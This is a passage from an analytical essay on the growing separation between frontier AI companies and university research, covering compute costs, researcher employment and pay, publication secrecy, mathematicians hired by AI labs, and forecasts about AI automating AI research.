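Such a cluster is still useful. At 40% of their top speed, 300 H100s do about 10^22 calculations a day, so in a month they could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. If Barnett's trend continued, a typical compute-heavy innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 calculations, or about three months on this cluster. A university could still develop one, but only by giving the project the whole machine for a term.

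In 2021, company models for recognising images were already 29 times as large, on average, as university ones. Academics' demand for GPUs from Canada's national computing service had grown 25-fold since 2013, and Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the service could meet only 20% of it.

### Who employs the researchers

The best employment data come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched people who had published AI papers to confidential employment records at the US Census Bureau. The study followed 42,000 researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing and could no longer be tracked through a citation database. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

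"Industry" here means any employer other than a college, university or similar school, so it includes hospitals. Older researchers who left universities often went to work in health care. Anyone who had published mostly on AI counts as an AI researcher, even if they had published only one paper. The share working at frontier laboratories must therefore be far smaller than the 68%.

Now 3.4% of academic AI researchers leave for industry each year, up from 2.2% before the rise began in the 2010s. The rate is higher among those under 40, for whom it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, all of the increase in this younger group came from moves to firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. About 70% of those who leave are still in industry five years later.

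Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with similar researchers who moved from one university to another. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, which makes this comparison fairer than one with researchers who stayed put. Three years after the move, those in industry published 64% fewer papers a year, relative to the others, and obtained about six times as many patents, though their chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

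The Chicago data end before ChatGPT appeared, and the newer evidence is mixed. The share of new American AI PhDs who joined companies rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. But Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, says that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new PhDs went into academia instead of industry. Two years of data are not enough to show a lasting reversal, but the move out of universities may slow.

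### Who publishes

At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, but has since fallen. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, and found that company participation peaked between 2018 and 2021.

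The trend differs between branches of AI. *Exploring the relationship between team institutional composition and novelty in academic papers* (2026) found that the share of language research papers written jointly by universities and companies rose every year from 2010 to 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports a rapid rise in computer vision after 2020 but a sharp fall in machine learning, where only 11.4% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had a company author. That fall is probably exaggerated, because the share of author pairs from two different countries also dropped sharply in the same papers, to 5%. The most likely reason for both drops is that the database is missing many authors' employers.

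Companies produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 and universities 68%, by Stanford HAI's count. A data series from the writer Dror Poleg also shows company authors on only a small minority of AI articles as late as 2025. Among each year's 100 most cited AI papers, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Citations are a better test than total output, since companies might publish few papers but influential ones. These rankings can still change as citations accumulate, and they put papers written jointly by companies and universities in a separate category.

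### Papers written together

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) covers joint work up to the end of 2025. The study examined about 127,000 preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or instead of formal publication, and used a language model to sort the authors' employers into universities and companies. Preprints are more current than conference papers, but nobody has selected them for quality.

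| Year | Papers by mixed university-company teams | Share of all papers | Share after estimating unknown employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,528 | 20% | 27% |
| 2022 | 3,186 | 22% | 27% |
| 2023 | 4,623 | 21% | 25% |
| 2024 | 6,412 | 19% | 25% |
| 2025 | 7,441 | 17% | 28% |

Mixed teams wrote almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2021, but the total number of papers grew even faster. It is unclear whether the mixed teams' share rose or fell, because the program could not identify the authors' employers for 37% of the 2025 papers. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 such papers by hand for each year and assumed that the rest were similar. With a sample of 50, the estimated share for 2025 could easily be off by four or five percentage points, which is more than the whole change since 2021.

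Maganur and Kejriwal also compare the number of mixed papers with what they would expect if authors chose their partners at random. By their counts, about 28% of authors work at companies. For a random team of five, the chance of including both kinds of author would be

1 − 0.72^5 − 0.28^5 ≈ 0.80

because the team is unmixed only if all five come from universities or all five from companies. The actual number of mixed papers is between 23% and 37% of the number expected by chance, or between 33% and 47% after estimating the unknown employers.

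The researchers take this as evidence of a deep institutional divide, but random choice is a demanding standard. People mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so any two universities would probably also look divided by this standard. The lack of a trend is more informative. The ratio hardly changed over five years, while the cost of training a leading model rose enormously, so the barrier to joint work seems old and stable.

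*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses conference data and finds that companies and universities collaborate much more than they did around 2010, though one of its measures has since declined. Some of this collaboration may be a single author who holds both a university post and a company post. AI World's analysis of the 2025 NeurIPS conference describes a growing number of such authors.

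### Money and pay

The simplest cause of the separation is that universities cannot afford the equipment. In 2021 American government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Drug research is also expensive, but in recent decades companies have paid for about half of it and public or charitable funders for the other half.

Pay has diverged too. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. Earnings of the best-paid 1% at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold. These figures exclude gains on shares and on unexercised stock options. A researcher who left a university for industry ended up earning 63% more than a similar one who moved between universities, compared with 23% more for scientists in general.

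Industry pay began rising quickly after AlexNet's success in 2012, and moves to large firms accelerated after the transformer paper in 2017. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that both advances made researchers more valuable to firms that already had large data sets and many computers. Their evidence is mainly the timing, but the cost of compute and the rise in pay plausibly reinforce each other. A researcher who wants to work on the largest models has to work somewhere with enough chips to train them, whatever the salary.

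High pay may also be making joint posts at companies and universities less common. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some professors reported no change in how often colleagues arrange such posts, but Bari, of New York University, thought they had declined because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

### What laboratories allow their staff to publish

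Rules on publication have tightened over the past decade. When OpenAI began in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce that publishing. In 2019 the company held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months. In 2023 it left the model's size, training data and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

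Google began restricting what its researchers published at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, who then led the company's AI research, had told staff to share their findings only after Google had turned them into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to get papers approved and now waited six months before releasing those it considered strategic for generative AI. One researcher there told the newspaper that it was hard to imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

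Statistics on disclosure fit these accounts. Stanford HAI finds that developers kept the training code secret for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Stanford HAI also reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024. It then fell to 40, according to Fudan University. The latest edition used different questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall.

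The papers that companies do publish have become more open. Coakley and colleagues checked whether each paper gave seven kinds of detail that help others repeat an experiment, such as the code, data and hardware. University papers scored higher until 2017, and company papers have scored higher since. The researchers suspect that companies now submit mainly academic-style work, along with results that no longer give them an advantage. If so, the number of company papers understates how separate companies are from universities, because the work that matters most to a company's products is the least likely to be published.

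### Whether separation keeps outside ideas out

None of these barriers stops frontier laboratories from reading outside research, so they could still be affected if that research sped up or stopped. Their staff can download almost anything universities publish, and much of it comes ready to use. In 2024, 64% of experimental papers at the five leading conferences provided code and relied on public data, compared with 11% in 2014. University researchers, however, can't get a training method that OpenAI keeps to itself. The separation therefore mainly restricts the flow of ideas out of the laboratories.

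The supply of open research isn't shrinking either, although many researchers have left universities. The number of preprints known to come only from universities rose from 5,241 in 2021 to 18,335 in 2025. All the figures in this section compare companies with university research *on AI*. Company laboratories could still get results from other sciences, such as a new theorem or a finding about the cortex, from journals, as anyone else would.

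Secrecy may also hold outsiders back less than their lack of chips does. Mertens and colleagues estimated how much of a model's score depends on its developer's own methods, after allowing for compute and for methods the whole industry shares. Company-specific methods explained about 14% of the differences in score across the whole sample. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Methods mattered more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. The compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates. The data end in March 2025, so the study provides little evidence about secret methods developed since.

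Although laboratories can read everything, three things could still slow the ideas coming in.

The most basic difficulty is the number of papers. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and many of the results may not hold up. Coakley and colleagues estimate that other researchers could reproduce about 64% of the experimental papers from 2024. They base this on an earlier attempt to repeat just 22 studies, which succeeded for six of the seven that shared both code and data and for five of the 15 that shared only data. To find out which papers are right, a laboratory has to use staff time and compute that it could otherwise spend testing its own ideas.

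Outsiders could do more of that testing if they had access to large models. In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an interface that lets researchers send requests and study the answers but not change how the model learns. Many other developers release the weights, so anyone with enough chips can train the model further, as Huan and colleagues did. But a neuroscientist with a new learning rule would need to train a model from the beginning, and downloaded weights help little with that. In the ablation studies, some improvements appeared only at a scale that universities cannot pay for. A published idea of this kind could go untested for years because university researchers could not show that it works and companies had no reason to try it.

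Outsiders also may not know which problems matter. Numerical analysts were able to improve Muon within a year because its designers had published the formula and the code. The academics who tested AlphaChip had much less information, because most of Google's chip designs are secret. If a laboratory's unpublished method contains an awkward piece of mathematics, no mathematician outside the laboratory will think to work on it.

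*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier study of about a million papers in various fields, which found that industrial and academic research had gradually become more similar. But companies' papers leave out the problems they keep secret, so published research could become more similar while the actual work moved apart.

A secretive laboratory also benefits from its competitors' openness. DeepSeek and Moonshot have publicly described using Muon, so outside mathematicians know it is worth improving, and OpenAI can read the mathematicians' improvements as easily as DeepSeek can. A secretive laboratory misses outside help only with problems that no open developer has made public. It will have more of these problems if its methods differ more from everyone else's.

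## Hiring, new companies and joint work across the boundary

A mathematician who joins a frontier laboratory can see its unpublished problems. Hiring could therefore undo some of the effects of secrecy, and AI companies have recently hired many scientists. Whether this weakens the boundary between companies and universities depends on what the recruits do and whether they return to universities.

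### Mathematicians inside AI companies

Mathematicians have left universities for OpenAI, Google and newer companies that specialise in mathematics, such as Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math Inc. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies have come to see the combination of machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. But the jobs vary, and only some are likely to make a general model more capable.

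Ernest Ryu's expertise is among the most relevant. Ryu studied optimization theory at UCLA, and in October 2025 he used ChatGPT to work on a question from 1983 about Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the lowest point of a function. The method takes larger steps downhill if its earlier steps were large, and nobody had proved that it always settles down instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful parts, so Ryu checked each attempt and fed the correct parts back. He solved a simplified version in about 12 hours of work and the full problem a few days later. Within months he had taken leave from UCLA to join OpenAI. Training a neural network is also a search for a low point, but his title there, member of the technical staff, doesn't show whether he works on training.

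Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, went to OpenAI to work on safety. He announced the move minutes after winning a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). He is on leave from Toronto and wants to use the formal methods of mathematics to evaluate AI systems and understand their decisions (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*). He moved because he thinks the best place to work on AI safety is inside a laboratory (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). In September he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which plans to publish ideas quickly without academic peer review (Be Giant, *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*).

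Levent Alpöge uses Anthropic's models to settle open problems. In July 2026 he announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when one can work backwards from a formula's outputs to its inputs. Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem, as Roytburg reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). The company thus answered a question from a university mathematician, which tested its model but did not give it a better way to train one.

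At the newer companies, mathematicians work more directly on AI systems. Ken Ono moved from the University of Virginia to Axiom Math, founded by his former student Carina Hong, where his work includes writing problems to test the company's models. Harmonic trains its Aristotle system to write proofs in Lean. In January 2024, Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich proposed a Lean proof of a precise version of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. In 2025 Math Inc's system, Gauss, finished the proof in three weeks. Math Inc posted it online, so other developers can train models on it.

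Some scientists join AI companies to do work other than improving models. Tiku reports that Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors between May and July 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs. A count of well-known recruits would therefore overstate how much outside knowledge goes into AI development.

It would also miss mathematicians who help without changing jobs. In 2024 Epoch AI recruited more than 60 of them to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. OpenAI paid for the project and received most of the problems and solutions. Some contributors learned this only afterwards. In February 2026 another group set ten research questions in a challenge called First Proof, and AI models solved over half of them within a week. Good tests help developers see which training methods work, so the mathematicians who write them contribute indirectly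 to AI capability.

### A survey of younger mathematicians

Ryu, Tsimerman and Ono already had established careers. The best evidence about younger researchers is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), a survey by Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT. They had planned only a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, according to DeepTech's Chinese news report *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). They collected 268 anonymous replies between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% came from graduate students and the rest from postdoctoral researchers, according to *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群* (2026), on the Chinese blog 严肃的人口学八卦.

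Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main results:

| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

These answers show a sharp change in mood, but they are weak evidence about how many people will leave. The career question asked only whether the chance of staying had gone up or down "over the last couple of months", so a student whose chance fell from 60% to 55% would have given the same answer as one whose chance fell to 5%. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but no more than 8% had decided to. Someone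 who gives up on academic mathematics may also go to a bank or a school instead of an AI company.

The sample is also a problem, because participation was voluntary and most respondents were in the United States. Worried students had more reason than contented ones to fill in the questionnaire. Interviews elsewhere found happier students. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he felt more motivated to read textbooks now that AI could direct him to exactly the results he needed.

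Many young researchers would have left anyway. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that 53% of people in science and engineering as a whole leave academia at the end of their PhD. Roytburg reports that cuts to the US National Science Foundation had reduced federal funding for mathematics research by roughly 72%, and that PhD admissions at top research universities were down 15% in autumn 2026. These cuts probably made some respondents more pessimistic, although the career question covered only the months since mid-July, when AI was solving famous problems. Nearly all the replies arrived before OpenAI released its October results, so the mood may have worsened since.

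The survey's accounts of secrecy may matter more for AI than its career figures. Some respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work or listing ideas for future research in their papers, because a colleague with a strong model might solve those problems first. In one case DeepTech recounts, a research group shared a problem with a visitor who agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed them a complete AI-generated proof. Until recently, universities published nearly everything, and most of the secrecy was at companies. If mathematicians start to hide their best questions, AI developers will lose some of their remaining free access to outside research.

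### The older route from physics

Physicists began moving into AI well before mathematicians did. In Sequoia's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, an interview recorded shortly before Roberts joined OpenAI in 2024, he says that physicists who left academia used to go into quantitative finance and later data science. AI companies may therefore have hired some physicists who would otherwise have gone to banks rather than stayed in physics departments. Counting every such recruit as a loss to physics would exaggerate the damage.

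Roberts thinks physicists are well suited to the work, though he agreed that some are just following others into the field. They are used to proposing a simple model, testing it and revising it, which is quick to do in AI because experiments on small networks take little time. They also have mathematics for relating small parts to the behaviour of a whole. For example, they can calculate the pressure of a gas from the average motion of its molecules without tracking any one of them. Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin wrote a book that applies the same approach to neural networks, with weights in place of molecules.

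Roberts later became a core contributor to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI attributes o1's abilities to reinforcement learning, so his role suggests that physicists make good AI researchers, but not that physics supplied the method. Most of the statistical physics in his book is also old, so a physicist trained in 1990 could have brought the same tools.

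### Three companies that join AI to another science

Scientists and AI researchers also work together in *spinouts*, new companies founded by people leaving a laboratory or university to develop work begun there. Three well-funded examples show that AI has contributed much to other sciences, with little visible benefit to AI in return.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs using the approach behind AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. Max Jaderberg worked on game-playing programs at DeepMind before becoming a leader of Isomorphic's AI research. The two companies built AlphaFold 3 together and published it in *Nature* in May 2024. They released the code only six months later and restricted the model's weights to non-commercial use. In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a stronger system and reported its test results,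 but disclosed little about how it works.

There is no public example of a method going from Isomorphic into Gemini or another general model. But such a transfer would be easier to miss here than at any other company, because Isomorphic and Google DeepMind have the same chief executive and their staff could share a useful result without publishing it.

Several members of a Meta research group founded EvolutionaryScale after Meta disbanded the group in 2023. At Meta, Alexander Rives and his colleagues had trained language models on proteins, which are chains of amino acids that can be written as strings of letters. The models learned by filling in hidden letters, as BERT had with words. The company's model ESM3 had 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 calculations to train. The team used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest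 one known. They described the work in *Science* in 2025 and released the weights of a much smaller version of the model.

In November 2025 the team moved to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, and Rives became its head of science. Within a few years of leaving a technology company, the team had returned to non-commercial science, bringing skills in large-scale AI engineering that may help biologists a great deal. Nobody has publicly shown that a leading general language model uses a component from ESM3.

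Periodic Labs has the most plausible route from scientific work back to AI progress. Liam Fedus led OpenAI's work on training models after their initial text-prediction stage, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk led materials research at Google DeepMind. They started the company in 2025 with $300 million to combine AI models with automated laboratories that make and test new materials. A model proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result becomes training data for the next attempt. This gives physics and chemistry something like the automatic checking that Lean gives mathematics, though each check takes far longer and costs far more.

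Periodic also planned to help a chipmaker deal with heat in its chips. If that work succeeds, it could eventually make computing cheaper for every AI developer. Periodic's experimental data may not spread as easily, because the company advertised it at launch as data that exists nowhere else and has good reason to keep it private. So far, there is no documented use of Periodic's methods or data in a general model. Meanwhile, OpenAI lost a senior researcher who knew how to train general models, so founding Periodic may have slightly slowed progress in general AI at first.

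### Science teams inside the laboratories

The large companies have their own science teams, whose results can reach the people who train models without leaving the company. The best evidence that this happens is from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaEvolve system shortened Gemini's training, though outside science contributed little to that saving.

Work on mathematics reached Google's general products by another path. In 2024 Google DeepMind gave specialised systems the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and one of the systems wrote its proofs in Lean. A year later the company used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, which wrote in ordinary English. It had trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques and a collection of high-quality worked solutions. Within weeks it offered a related version to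 paying customers. Mathematical knowledge helped to train a general model, but it was the kind used to prepare for competitions and did not require any new theorem.

Company mathematicians also write papers with professors. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University spent several months testing AlphaEvolve with DeepMind mathematicians Adam Wagner and Bogdan Georgiev. They found that the system did better when their instructions included encouragement, though they did not know why. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on a question about ways to shuffle a set of objects. The overnight run led Ellenberg and his colleagues to a pattern that mathematicians had overlooked for about 50 years.

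Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues had a similar experience working with Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, who worked for DeepMind at the time. Gemini Deep Think and a non-public system built by Salafatinos proved a simple case so clearly that the mathematicians saw how to prove a much more general result.

These projects brought professors and company researchers into closer contact than reading each other's papers would have. But the professors needed someone inside DeepMind to give them access, and the published benefits went mainly to mathematics. DeepMind learned where its systems succeed and how to instruct them. Such lessons could improve later models, but only Google could show whether they did.

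### Money and trust between companies and universities

Most formal partnerships send money and computing power to universities. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepTech reports that the programme will pay for workshops, checks of AI-assisted results and work on professional standards, and will give researchers access to models. Anthropic has extended free use of Claude to more scientists, and OpenAI plans to offer free access to up to 200,000 researchers.

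A commenter on Tao's blog calculated that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year research posts, and objected that much of the money would help AI companies digest their own results. Free access could still help AI development if scientists tell the companies where the models fail, but scientists can give this product feedback without knowing how the companies train the models.

Joint work also depends on trust, which has become scarce. In Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Fields medallists warn of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. The declaration urged companies not to treat unsolved problems merely as tests for their models, and over 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days, according to DeepTech.

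This distrust helped end a collaboration between AI companies and students at the California Institute of Technology. In August 2026 the students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits for a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. They expected about $50,000, but Anthropic agreed to the full amount and OpenAI matched it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that some two thousand mathematicians then signed an open letter against the event, partly because they feared that the companies would take credit for the students' work. OpenAI withdrew, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to stop working together. A non-profit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the support, and the students changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results.

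About two thousand people also applied to take part or judge, so the mathematicians had not rejected AI. Many of them wanted more say over how companies work with their field. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends lasting partnerships guided by mathematicians and centred on students and other trainees. Unlike a gift of computing credits, such partnerships would keep young researchers in contact with both sides.

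### Whether the boundary is weakening

One can see all this movement as eroding the boundary. Professors on leave still have colleagues and students at their universities, and they learn which problems matter to a company. If they return, they can choose research with those problems in mind. Rives's move to Biohub and the papers written with DeepMind fit this account.

The same movement could instead drain universities, which lose people while gaining little knowledge of what companies do. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis described a small example of what can get lost. He had already left academia to start a machine-learning company when he found what he considers his best theorem. He was too busy to publish a proof, so he mentioned the result on the last slide of a talk. He now thinks that claiming it removed the incentive for anyone else to write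 it up.

Both accounts imply that outside knowledge reaches AI companies for now, but they differ on whether the supply will continue. A company that hires a 40-year-old mathematician gains twenty years of training. If such recruits never return to teach, and students also give up on the field, fewer people will learn the subject deeply enough to replace the recruits. This drain of talent could therefore speed up AI in the short run but leave it with less outside help later. The later loss may be small if AI systems can do the mathematics themselves.

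Several kinds of record would help to distinguish erosion from a drain:

| What to track | Expected under erosion | Expected under a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Professors on leave at AI companies | Most return | Most resign from their universities |
| People with posts on both sides | They keep supervising students and publishing | Their university work shrinks |
| University posts left by recruits | Departments fill them | Many stay empty |
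| Training methods | They move in both directions | They move into companies only |

Existing career data fit a drain from universities better. In the employment records that Akcigit and colleagues analysed, about 70% of the academic AI researchers who left for industry were still there five years later. At most about 30% can therefore have returned to universities, and the true share is probably lower because some will have retired or left the country. But the records end in 2021 and don't cover number theorists who went on leave in 2026. Such leaves usually last a year or two, so the first useful figures on mathematicians should be available by about 2028.

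Comparing departments would give better evidence than counting departures. Researchers could match mathematics departments that lost someone to an AI company with similar departments that did not, and follow their hiring, student numbers and joint papers for several years. They would need data that distinguish frontier laboratories from other employers, and most existing data do not. They would also need to account for cuts in American research funding, because a department that lost someone to OpenAI might leave the post empty for lack of money.

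The movement of training methods is the hardest of these to measure and the most relevant to AI progress. Professors who return to their universities may be unable to discuss what they learned, because companies normally require employees to keep methods confidential. Their moves would count as returns in the career data, but mathematicians outside the company would learn nothing new about its unpublished problems. To detect a real exchange, researchers could interview people who have returned and check whether their later papers address problems they first met inside a company, and whether the company then used the solutions.

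## What forecasters and plans to slow AI assume

Career records and citations contain little information about methods that companies keep secret. People close to those methods may know more, so their forecasts are a separate kind of evidence. The evidence is weak because many of these forecasters work for AI companies, and because interviewers rarely ask them how much AI depends on other sciences. Readers have to infer the answer from what each forecaster thinks would hold AI back.

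### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes much of this change to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems. In autumn 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward.

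Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research can do without those abilities. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them by itself, but an AI company wants a training recipe that produces a better model, even if no one can explain why the recipe works. According to Patel, progress in deep learning over the past fifteen years "has not required much new theory". If so, a system that can work nonstop through well-defined problems would be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

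Patel treats mathematics as a preview of AI research, not as a cause of its progress. The argument depends on the skill that the proofs reveal, so it would be just as strong if nobody ever used the theorems.

The history of language models mostly supports him on theory. Shazeer could not explain why SwiGLU worked, and theorists are still trying to explain Muon. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers already saw attention as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long texts. If Douglas is right, researchers did not have to wait for a discovery in another science to invent the transformer, though inventions often look obvious afterwards.

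But AI research that needs little *new* theory can still rely on old theory. Muon's designers used a calculation from 1971, the Newton-Schulz iteration. Patel also says AI systems have a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, which would make old research outside AI more useful. A system that had read all of numerical analysis might have tried the Newton-Schulz iteration on neural networks years before anyone did. AI research could then use more work from other sciences while depending less on their new discoveries, at least until it had gone through the existing work.

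Cindy Wu objected that researchers must define a measure of progress before a machine can improve on it, and that defining the measure is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that better training data has come mainly from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

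That last point is Patel's most direct claim about outside expertise, and he bases it on his experiment with Han. The experiment covered only the stage in which models learn to predict text. Specialists may matter more in later training and testing, for which companies have paid mathematicians to write difficult problems.

Patel also cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase. If so, less than half of the acceleration came from other factors, including extra chips and ideas from other sciences.

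### Erdil's longer forecast

Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, is a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios. They disagree about how likely a *software-only singularity* is, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

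For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doubts that better software can make up for a fixed supply of compute and data. Kokotajlo expects AI to stop needing so much data fairly quickly once AI systems do the research.

Erdil had explained his emphasis on the wider economy when he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on the same podcast in 2025. They compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Similarly, AI improved over the past decade while compute grew enormously, and that growth needed chip factories, power stations and willing investors, which software alone cannot supply.

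Progress in other sciences matters more on Erdil's view, but mainly through its effect on chips, data and money. He and Patel do not disagree about whether AI lacks theories from biology or mathematics. A physicist who made chips cheaper to manufacture would help loosen the limits Erdil describes, but a pure mathematician probably would not.

Shorter forecasts also leave less time for other sciences to contribute. Marblestone's brain maps, which might take ten years, would come too late if Patel is right, but neuroscientists would have several years to use them if full automation arrives around 2040. A short forecast already implies that slow research elsewhere will contribute little, so citing the forecast as evidence for that conclusion would be circular.

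### What AI researchers named as obstacles

In 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers with direct experience of AI development. Each chose a past project that lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone with 900 times as much thinking available. They then considered how quickly the company could make three, ten and thirty years of progress.

They named three main bottlenecks: compute for large experiments, the time those experiments take to run, and real-world data. One of them described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Another warned that some methods fail in small tests and work only in large ones, so running many small experiments would not solve the problem.

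Outside science has its clearest role in the remark about data. The researcher who made it pointed out that work on robots, protein folding and fusion reactors needs physical measurements, which would arrive very slowly compared with AI thinking. It might therefore be best to use the extra thinking to build laboratories that return results quickly.

None of the three bottlenecks is a shortage of ideas from other fields, but the interviews were unlikely to reveal one. The scenario assumed that each company had a nearly unlimited supply of thinking, and therefore plenty of ideas. One researcher expected a new paradigm, comparable to the transformer, within three to ten years. Another suggested that AI could review the entire research literature, which no person can do.

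### Progress without much basic research

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) offers historical support for Patel's claim about theory. It draws on archives, publication data, and interviews with researchers, officials and technology executives. Koch and Peterson argue that AI researchers worked like basic scientists until the late 1980s, with large government grants and little supervision. Rival camps could not agree on what counted as progress, and government funders eventually lost patience.

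American officials then pushed the field towards *benchmarks*, shared sets of examples used to score every program's accuracy. Researchers could use the scores to settle arguments that theory had not, and newcomers could contribute quickly. Koch and Peterson attribute the rise of deep learning after 2012 to large data sets and faster computers rather than any major intellectual advance. They see this as a challenge to the common belief that science needs free exploration. The downside was that researchers abandoned other approaches, and the field became what Koch and Peterson call a monoculture.

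However, the exploration that AI skipped was mostly within its own field. Benchmarks made it easier for outside ideas to enter, since a good score counted wherever the method came from, and methods based on probability and statistics spread through AI in those years. The faster computers depended on decades of work in physics and engineering. Koch and Peterson therefore give good reason to doubt that AI needed much basic research of its own, but much less reason to doubt that it needed basic research from other fields. It is also impossible to observe what AI researchers would have found if they had explored more.

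### A treaty that restricts research

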